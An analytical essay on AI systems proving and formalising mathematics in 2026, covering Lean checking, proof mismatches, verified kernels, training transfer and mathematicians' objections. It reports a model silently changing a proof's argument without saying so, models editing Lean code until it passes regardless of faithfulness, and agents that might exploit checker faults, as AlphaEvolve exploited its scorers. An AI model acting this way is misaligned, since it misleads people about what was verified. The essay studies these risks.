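Famous conjectures attract people who will examine the statement. Timothy Chow made this point in a discussion started by *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025). He wrote that an ordinary referee would find it much harder to confirm that a lemma in a preprint matches its Lean version. OpenAI's October release raised this problem on a large scale. Buzzard found that about 38 of its 290 theorems with Lean code came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

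A Lean statement can also be precise but express a different theorem from the one people wanted. After OpenAI's advisers released Lean code for the existence of Yang–Mills theory, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the Millennium problem excludes that kind unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. No kernel can settle such a dispute, because it concerns the wording of the prize problem rather than the proof.

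Buzzard's second question can require unusual hardware to answer, though it sounds trivial. When Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He confirmed that the code compiled only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the third question, a trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and a program called Comparator checks whether the proof ends in exactly that statement. This prevents a changed definition deep in the code from altering the theorem without anyone noticing.

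### A Lean proof that didn't follow the paper

A Lean proof can pass all four tests without being a translation of the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and returned a valid Lean proof that did not confirm the original argument.

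The three then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean code and found two clear mismatches. One concerns a lemma about undoing a kind of differentiation for functions that repeat in two directions. Such a function is a sum of waves, and undoing this can magnify a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k. To keep the total finite, the proof has to assume that the original function is smooth enough for its high-frequency waves to be small.

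The paper assumes control of four more derivatives than the result controls. One of the four offsets the magnification, and the other three make the waves shrink like 1/k³, fast enough for a sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies to converge. The Lean code assumes control of five extra derivatives, so the waves shrink like 1/k⁴. Its lemma is therefore weaker than the paper's, though evidently strong enough for the rest of the formal proof.

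The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which both versions use to show that two solutions with the same initial conditions must agree. The Lean bound has an extra term that depends on how fast the velocity varies from place to place, and its proof uses a different argument. You can't derive the paper's bound from the Lean bound.

Neither mismatch shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. In that case the theorem would still be proved, but the Lean code would not verify the written proof, as many readers thought it did. Mathematicians who want to learn the method will read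 the written proof, and they have to referee it in the usual way.

Such mismatches arise because a model translating an argument into Lean keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards staying faithful to the original. If the original argument has a mistake, the model can get its code accepted only by departing from that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, Turing's example of a question that no program can always answer. Their result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't show that a particular lemma is hard to compare. The three also had Astra's help in finding the differences. *Unit* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a proof checker that records which definitions and lemmas each step uses, so that a reader can compare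 them with a detailed written proof.

### Checking the checker

Buzzard's fourth question became more pressing in 2026 because language models had become very good at finding faults in software. That summer, people used them to find several faults in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Those faults could in principle let a checker accept a false proof.

An agent might find it easier to exploit a fault in Lean than to prove the theorem, as AlphaEvolve exploited errors in its scoring programs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this danger theoretical so far, since he has never seen an agent attack Lean unasked. But the special-case argument needs a checker that remains reliable through millions of attempts by a capable system, and ordinary use had never tested Lean that way.

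The usual safeguard against a faulty proof checker is to run several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a fault. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted one that provably couldn't accept a false theorem. At the end of July he began a program that would justify each of its steps in set theory, separately for every proof it examined. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Its successor, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote the program and this proof under Breitner's close supervision.

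De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof shows whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted as true statements about sets. It could therefore accept a contradiction only if set theory were contradictory. The argument is slightly circular because Lean's official kernel checked this proof, but a fault in that kernel would matter here only if it had let through a mistake in this one proof.

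The proof covers con-leche's method but not the machinery that runs it, so a fault could still lie in the software that turns the program into machine code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to help prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. To go unnoticed, a fault would now have to affect two unrelated sets of software in the same way. The extra safety does not make con-leche slower. On a full export of Mathlib, it executes about 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

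### The falling cost of formal proof

Checking a formal proof was always easy, but writing one used to take so much work that few mathematicians did it. Thomas Hales announced his project to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. So for most of mathematics, the check that is supposed to make the subject special was available only in principle.

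This changed quickly, as a later result on sphere packing shows. Maryna Viazovska found the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, for which she won a Fields Medal, and then solved the 24-dimensional case with others. In 2024, a group of mathematicians began formalising the eight-dimensional proof by writing a detailed plan and translating it piece by piece. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026), Gauss, an AI system from the start-up Math, Inc., completed that formalisation in five days. Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, writing more than 200,000 lines of code.

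The five-day figure excludes the time people had already spent on preparatory work. The two-week figure is a fairer measure, although the second proof resembles the first.

Reliable formalisation took longer. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. *LeanMarathon* reports a test from around the same time in which Aristotle ran for tens of hours on two research papers about Erdős problems and failed on both. By September, Anthropic's agents could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant for the same task, thinks the result reveals nothing about mathematics itself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In November, Anthropic said the formalisation now took 30 hours.

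Easy translation of proofs into Lean strengthens the premise of the special-case argument, because developers can now formally check almost any written proof and use those checks as rewards in far more of mathematics than before. But it also weakens the argument by letting a system look for ideas in ordinary language, as OpenAI's did for Navier–Stokes, and use Lean only at the end. Scientists in other fields can use a system that reasons in ordinary language, even if they have no equivalent of Lean.

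Formalisation has also shown that referees miss errors. Axiom says that while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Mathematicians made discoveries for centuries even though referees let mistakes through. People therefore do not need perfect checking to make discoveries, and it would be surprising if every machine did.

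Programmers use formal checking too. Leonardo de Moura began Lean as a tool for verifying software. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the program. He expects language models to take over much of that work. Programmers would still face a version of Buzzard's first question, because a program can meet its formal specification and not do what its users need.

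### Whether training on mathematics carries over

Even if easy checking makes mathematics a special case, training on checkable problems might improve reasoning in general. A model could then use what it learned in fields where answers are harder to check.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models, all with extra training in reasoning, on mathematics, science, coding, planning and following instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics had not improved correspondingly at the other tasks.

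Models from different developers differ in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by imitating worked solutions, and others by reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers. The reinforcement learning copies improved across a range of subjects, while the imitation copies often became worse outside mathematics. The team attributes the difference to how much each method disturbed what the model had already learned.

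Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of training problems in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, with 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, coding, science, logic, simulation and table reading. Models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when they trained on other subjects, but for logic, simulation and tables they needed practice on the same kind of task. Models read much more about the first three subjects in their original training, so the rewards may mainly have brought out abilities they already had.

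A third experiment supports that reading but also gives reason for caution. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a mathematical version of Qwen at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. We therefore can't assume that a Qwen model that improves has learned from the content of its rewards. This caution applies to the controlled experiment by Huan and colleagues, which also used a Qwen model.

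These experiments suggest that the benefits of reinforcement learning on mathematics transfer somewhat, mostly to neighbouring subjects. They used small models and questions with known answers, and most of the training rewarded final answers instead of formal proofs. Scoring better on a physics test is also very different from finding new physics.

### Sciences with slow and noisy tests

A laboratory test is slower and less accurate than a Lean check. Suppose one chemical compound in 1,000 has some useful effect, and a test detects 80% of the useful compounds but also passes 5% of the useless ones. Of 100,000 compounds, 80 useful ones and about 5,000 useless ones pass, so fewer than 2% of the hits are real. Chemists deal with this by retesting the hits, which works well against random noise but doesn't help if every run uses the same contaminated chemical.

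Time is a problem even when the test is good. If each test takes a week and a laboratory can run 100 at once, 5,000 tests take nearly a year. At that pace, a system can't learn from its failures the way AlphaProof did with Lean, which checked each attempted proof almost immediately.

A laboratory test may also measure the wrong thing. A compound that kills cancer cells in a dish may do nothing for a patient, and finding out can take years. This problem is similar to misformalisation in mathematics, but worse, because nobody can resolve it by reading a definition carefully.

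So the special-case argument holds for one way of making discoveries, in which a weak system makes thousands of guesses and relies on the checker to find the good one. Few laboratories could test thousands of guesses. But a system with better judgement needs far fewer tests. If one idea in ten is right, 22 independent ideas give a 90% chance of at least one success, and many laboratories could test 22 ideas. A model's usefulness in other sciences therefore depends on how often its attempts are right before anyone checks them. The companies rarely publish that figure, and the most famous AI results in mathematics were published without it.

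Some sciences also have large stores of old measurements, which a system can consult as quickly as a proof checker. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over several decades. It is a narrow system, and it succeeded without anything like a proof checker's kernel.

Theoretical physics has used stored measurements in the same way. In 1915, the year he completed general relativity, Einstein tested it on paper against a known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century. A machine could make that comparison in a fraction of a second, but it could also adjust a bad theory until it matched the known figure. Physicists were more impressed by the bending of starlight because astronomers first measured it in 1919, after the theory had predicted it.

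## How general the systems were and what people supplied

Easy checking helps both narrow provers and general-purpose models, so it can't explain how general a system needs to be. Finding that out requires comparing the systems and the work people did for them. For unreleased models, the table relies on what the companies have disclosed.

| Case | System | Who chose the problem | Who found the approach | What checked the answer | New? |
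|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 olympiad | Two specialised systems, with help from Gemini | Contest committee | The systems | Lean, a geometry engine and human markers | No |
| 2025 olympiad | General-purpose models | Contest committee | The models | Human markers | No |
| Record constructions | A narrow loop around a general-purpose model | Mostly people | People set up the search, and the loop found the constructions | A scoring program, then exact calculation or human proof | Yes |
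| October 2025 Erdős claims | A general-purpose model | Erdős, through Bloom's list | Authors of older papers | People who read those papers | No |
| Later Erdős problems | General-purpose models, alone or in agents | Erdős, through Bloom's list | Mostly the models, often close to earlier human work | Lean or expert readers | Some, mostly minor |
| Unit distance disproof | A general-purpose model | Erdős, through OpenAI's collection | The model | AI graders, then specialists | Yes |
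| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents running one model | OpenAI's researchers | The agents, with people steering | Lean | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude, a general-purpose model | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude, though accounts differ on the main idea | Lean and independent checkers | Yes |

In every case, people chose the problem or wrote the list it came from. Alberto writes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that even the unit distance disproof came from OpenAI's usual evaluations of a new model. The October release began the same way. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the success rate was about 9%. That figure is rough because some answers are partial and OpenAI chose which problems to include.

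People chose every problem, so the table can't show whether choosing a good one takes general intelligence. It gives more evidence about finding an approach, which the systems did in several cases with little or no mathematical help.

### Breadth or budget

Tristan Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) take up the comparison and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, the systems that produced the best-known mathematical results of 2026 were general-purpose models or agents built on them.

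Research may need that breadth, although olympiad proofs and record constructions did not. The unit distance proof applied number theory to geometry, and a model that has read widely is more likely to make such a connection, but that is breadth within mathematics. A system could know all of mathematics and be useless at everything else, but the table includes no such system.

The other explanation is that general-purpose models got most of the money. In *Math 2.0*, the slides of a lecture he gave in October, Tao (2026) gives three reasons why AI companies put mathematics ahead of other applications: proofs can be checked objectively, they need no physical experiments, and there is a large, reliable literature to learn from. These reasons also apply to specialised provers, but companies make their money from general-purpose models, and Hindustan Times describes famous problems as an unusual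 form of marketing for them. A company has good commercial reasons to solve such a problem with the model it hopes to sell, even if a specialised prover would have been cheaper.

DeepMind's trial on nine Erdős statements comes closest to a direct comparison. Gemini with Lean succeeded and AlphaProof alone failed, but AlphaProof had too little computing time for a fair test.

A controlled experiment would train three models of the same design.

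- A small specialist reads a large library of mathematics.
- A generalist reads the same library and nine times as much text about everything else.
- A large specialist reads the same library and nine times as much additional mathematics, most of it machine-generated.

All three would then practise proofs in the same way and get the same computing time per test problem. The researchers would also have to confirm that the specialists are narrow, for instance by asking them to plan a journey or summarise a contract.

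If the generalist beat only the small specialist, it might have won because it had trained on ten times as much text. Comparing it with the large specialist rules out that explanation. If the large specialist did as well as the generalist, problems of that kind would not need breadth beyond mathematics. If the generalist won, breadth would have helped, but a better choice of extra mathematics might still close the gap.

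If the generalist solved 6% of open problems and the large specialist 3%, each model would have to attempt about 750 problems for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Recently solved but unpublished problems, like those in First Proof, would be more practical. If the success rates there were 70% and 50%, about 90 problems would be enough. Training three large models would still be very expensive, and small ones might not solve anything hard enough to be interesting.

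A Chinese project may provide some evidence without a controlled experiment. The Indian Express reports that eight institutions formed the Yau Laboratory Alliance in October and plan a network of more than 1,000 scientists working on specialised AI models for mathematics. If one of these models settled a problem as hard as the unit distance problem, that would be strong evidence that research doesn't need a general-purpose model. A failure would be weaker evidence that it does, unless the alliance had as much computing power as the American companies.

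### Systems that fit neither label

AlphaEvolve puts a broad model inside a narrow loop, so neither "narrow" nor "broad" describes the whole system. The effect of replacing the model with something simpler matters more than the label.

Duan and colleagues replaced AlphaGeometry's language model with random choices and a faster engine, and did about as well as the original on 30 olympiad geometry problems. For cap sets, FunSearch needed a language model, but almost any model trained on enough code would do. On the nine Erdős statements in Lean, smaller Gemini models proved nothing, though a smaller model isn't necessarily a narrower one. These differences may reflect how much guidance the rest of the system gives. A geometry engine needs only one useful point from a limited range of choices, and the cap-set program scores every attempt, but an unfinished Lean proof gets no partial credit.

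Hybrids count against the claim that discovery needs general intelligence unless the model inside is itself generally intelligent. A defender of the claim could instead count the people as part of the system. Every case in the table would then include general intelligence, because people took part in all of them. But their involvement doesn't show that the steps the machine did by itself needed general intelligence, just as a person pressing a calculator's keys doesn't show that long division needs it.

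### Research as a set of bounded services

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could develop as a growing collection of services. Each service would do a bounded job with limited time and resources. Together they could cover any task, including developing new services, without any single agent pursuing broad goals of its own. In mathematics, one service might search the literature, another might look for proofs, and a third might translate them into Lean.

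The 2024 olympiad entry similarly used separate systems for guessing answers, proving theorems and doing geometry. OpenAI also divided the Navier–Stokes work between groups of agents, Codex and GPT-6 Astra.

By 2026, however, the same general-purpose model could do most of these bounded jobs when given different instructions. This is compatible with Drexler's main argument, which is about whether advanced AI has to be an independent agent with open-ended goals, but it does not support the stronger claim that a collection of specialists is enough for research. Dividing the work also added little in DeepMind's proof search, where a simple loop around one good model proved all nine statements that the elaborate agent had proved.

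Research is also hard to divide because the question often changes during the work. Colton's theorem about drawings of divisors developed alongside its proof. A service that can only prove or refute the statement it receives can't suggest a better question. Somebody also has to decide which jobs are worth doing. In the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI's researchers decided when to move agents from one problem to another.

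### Formalisation as a path to general AI

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, proposed a different route in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). One part of his system would translate mathematics from ordinary language into formal statements, and another would try to prove them. The successes would become training data for both parts, so that the system could learn from the whole mathematical literature with little human help. He expected the system's reasoning to be useful well beyond mathematics, starting with writing software.

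Szegedy was right that machines would learn to translate mathematics. In November 2026 Quanta Magazine reported a formal proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (11 = 3 + 3 + 5, for example). Harald Helfgott had claimed a proof in 2013, and his argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. Around the same time, Axiom Math announced formalisations of the Weil conjectures and of the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. According to Quanta Magazine, AI will eventually formalise all of human mathematics.

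There is less evidence that formalisation leads to general AI. AlphaProof came closest to Szegedy's recipe because it learned from machine-translated statements, but it remained a narrow prover. Claude was already a general-purpose model when it formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, so its skill in formalisation seems to have come from broad ability with language and code. However, companies don't disclose how much they train their models on formal proofs, so such training may have improved general reasoning more than outsiders know. In the published experiments on small models, training on mathematics helped mostly with related subjects.

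### Proof digestion

A third group thinks that this argument about provers leaves out most of mathematics. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls human understanding the real product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs the residue. At a Stanford symposium in the spring of 2026, Terence Tao introduced the term "proof digestion" for simplifying a proof, explaining it and connecting it to earlier results and future questions. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026), he suggested judging success by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions".

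The Jacobian conjecture is an example of what people add by digesting a result. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using one polynomial for each entry of the new list. For example, F(x, y) = (x + y², y) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map magnifies tiny areas, is 1 everywhere. The map (u, v) → (u − v², v) reverses it. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original.

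A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easy to check. You expand the determinant, confirm that it is constant, and find two different points that the map sends to the same place. Alpöge posted one in July after a friend asked him about the conjecture. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing". But in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, published that month, Tao (2026) starts from the fact that a nonzero determinant lets you reverse the map near each point. The counterexample therefore shows that a polynomial map can be reversible near every point, with the same magnification everywhere, and still not be reversible as a whole. The formula alone doesn't explain why this happens or which other maps behave the same way.

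In his October lecture at Caltech, Tao set these ideas in a broader history. He calls the traditional state of mathematics "Math 1.0". Proofs were scarce, so journals, prizes and careers came to depend on finding them. This made some sense, because anyone who solved a hard problem had usually gained insight along the way. Now that AI can supply many proofs, a solved problem is no longer good evidence of insight. Tao thinks that pursuing only solutions has become "actively harmful" to the subject. His "Math 2.0" would instead use AI to support the mathematical community and its understanding.

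Tao also compares open problems to lighthouses because they help people explore the mathematics around them. Failed attempts and partial results can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, so they may miss those lessons if a machine goes straight to the answer. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can list the ideas that people would have had.

However, Tao's argument is about what mathematics is for, not what machines can do. If success means that a person understands the proof, no machine, however capable, can achieve it without a person. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI made a similar point at Stanford when he said, "You have to do the understanding for yourself." That doesn't show that a machine would be bad at simplifying or explaining proofs. People at Anthropic have already greatly shortened the Riemann proof, and Tao lets an AI maintain the public summary of his views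 on AI.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that getting answers can't be separated from understanding them, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. If this also applies to machines, a system that is good only at finding proofs should be bad at choosing the next question. Unlike a definition of what mathematics is for, this prediction could be tested.

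### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, James Maynard, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska, published a letter titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (full text in Tao 2026). They accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, but object that AI companies treat these problems as benchmarks, while for mathematicians solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

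According to the letter, after somebody solves a famous problem, other mathematicians normally discuss the proof, simplify it and isolate its methods until it can appear in a textbook. The companies' announcements often come too quickly for a proper paper or full credit to earlier work. The letter warns that ideas from AI will "never become fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. It also defends the training of students, who often get problems chosen to develop their skills rather than because anyone urgently needs the answers.

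By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed. Timothy Gowers did not, and explained why on his blog. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind writing for himself, predicts that the objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that the classification of finite simple groups was too long for any one person to absorb. He also compares hard proofs to finding longitude, once a great scientific problem, which people with no expertise can now do using GPS.

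The comparison with GPS works for people who only want to use a result, but the engineers who built it had to understand how relativity affects its clocks. If nobody understands a machine's proof, mathematicians can still cite the theorem, but they will find it harder to adapt the method to the next problem.

The other reply is by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. He agrees that understanding matters more than results, but thinks the medallists should have criticised their own institutions, which have long rewarded mathematicians for publishing as much as possible. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while staying weak in other ways. His point about institutions weakens the letter's complaint against the companies. His second point is relevant to whether machines will learn the rest of the job too, which the letter leaves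 open.

OpenAI said in September that it wanted mathematicians to help decide how AI can support mathematical understanding, and it helped set up an independent advisory group. According to Hindustan Times, the group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed some of the group's other recommendations when it released its 722 manuscripts but rejected this request, saying it had to keep evaluating its internal models to develop tools for mathematics and other sciences.

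### Conjectures and theories

Machines can easily produce plausible conjectures. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, and a program that looks for such patterns might output the conjecture that it always does. The pattern fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, or 41². The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* quotes Tao as saying that people can now generate thousands of theories for a single problem and that the bottleneck has moved to evaluating them. A search for counterexamples can rule out some false conjectures, but it doesn't show whether a true one is worth proving.

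Inventing a modest concept doesn't require a general-purpose model. In the 1990s Colton's program HR, which combined simple mathematical ideas into new ones, came up with numbers that are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 9 has three divisors and is divisible by 3. Colton's *Refactorable Numbers – A Machine Invention* (1999) discusses the theorem that every odd number of this kind is a square. This is true because the divisors of a number n pair up, d with n/d, unless n is a square. A number that isn't a square therefore has an even number of divisors, and an even number can't divide an odd one. It later turned out that two mathematicians had already defined these numbers in 1990.

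*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* describes a more ambitious system from 2026. The system makes conjectures about polyhedra, tries to prove them, and uses the results to decide what to look at next. For a cube, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and many other solids also give 2. A square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, because it has a hole. Mathematicians who studied such exceptions eventually developed homology, a general method of counting holes. The system recovered that concept from some linear algebra and data about polyhedra. This is more like theory-building than anything in the table, but people had chosen a starting point that they knew could lead to a good concept.

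AlphaEvolve's failed searches also led people to formulate new conjectures. One of the Yau alliance's aims is to generate conjectures. In none of these cases did a machine by itself pose a question that many mathematicians then took up.

The lack of such a case by the end of 2026 is only weak evidence that machines can't do it, because it takes a long time to see that a theory is good. Galois died in 1832, and his work on equations wasn't published until 1846. In the interview *Terence Tao*, Patel tells Tao that a better theory in astronomy can at first make worse predictions than the one it replaces, and that recognition can take decades. If a model had built an important theory in September 2026, mathematicians might not recognize its importance for years.

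*From solving to 'digesting'*, a CNA commentary by a mathematician, gives an example of what a new question can achieve. MRI scans used to take half an hour or more, and mathematicians asked whether a machine could reconstruct the image from far fewer measurements. To see why this might work, suppose that a list of 100 numbers is zero except for one unknown entry. Two measurements are enough to find it, rather than 100. If the entries add up to 5, and add up to 185 after each is multiplied by its position, the nonzero entry is a 5 in position 185/5 = 37. Compressed sensing extends this idea to images that contain only a little information. The commentator believes that current models would not have known to ask the question. This is a judgement rather than a test result, but nobody has yet produced a clear counterexample.

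People also supplied the theories that the machines used. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in 2026, Tao said that AI owes its success to "very mature theories and textbooks", according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Human mathematicians depend on textbooks too, so the machines' results are just as real, but the cases provide little evidence of what a machine could do in a field where nobody has built the theory yet.

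### Good at mathematics but uneven elsewhere

Some people expected success in mathematics to show that a machine was generally intelligent. Patel, in *Grant Sanderson*, recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson thought it would be one more benchmark, and he was right. Models also improved at many other things, but winning gold in mathematics did not give them every other ability. The same interview also covers why good writing needs a sense of what readers are thinking, which AI still lacks.

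Tao calls this pattern of ability "jagged". In his October slides, he contrasts the models' success on open problems with their poor performance on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data. Their performance is also uneven within mathematics, since most problems at the research frontier remain unsolved even after heavy spending. A model can also prove a difficult theorem and make an elementary mistake. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts in October because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two.

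A system that does some tasks well and others badly may still have general intelligence, as a great mathematician who writes badly does. General intelligence covers most intellectual tasks, not all of them, so a few failures don't rule it out, and neither does one bad attempt at an unfamiliar job. It matters more whether the system improves with instruction and practice, as a new employee does. A model that excelled at mathematics but failed at most ordinary intellectual work, even after such help, would not be general.

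The general-purpose models of 2026 are harder to classify. They do many ordinary tasks well but have scattered weaknesses, so reasonable people can disagree about whether they meet the definition. Anyone who cites them as evidence that discovery needs general intelligence has to use their performance outside mathematics to show that they are general, because the argument is circular if their theorems are the only reason for calling them general.
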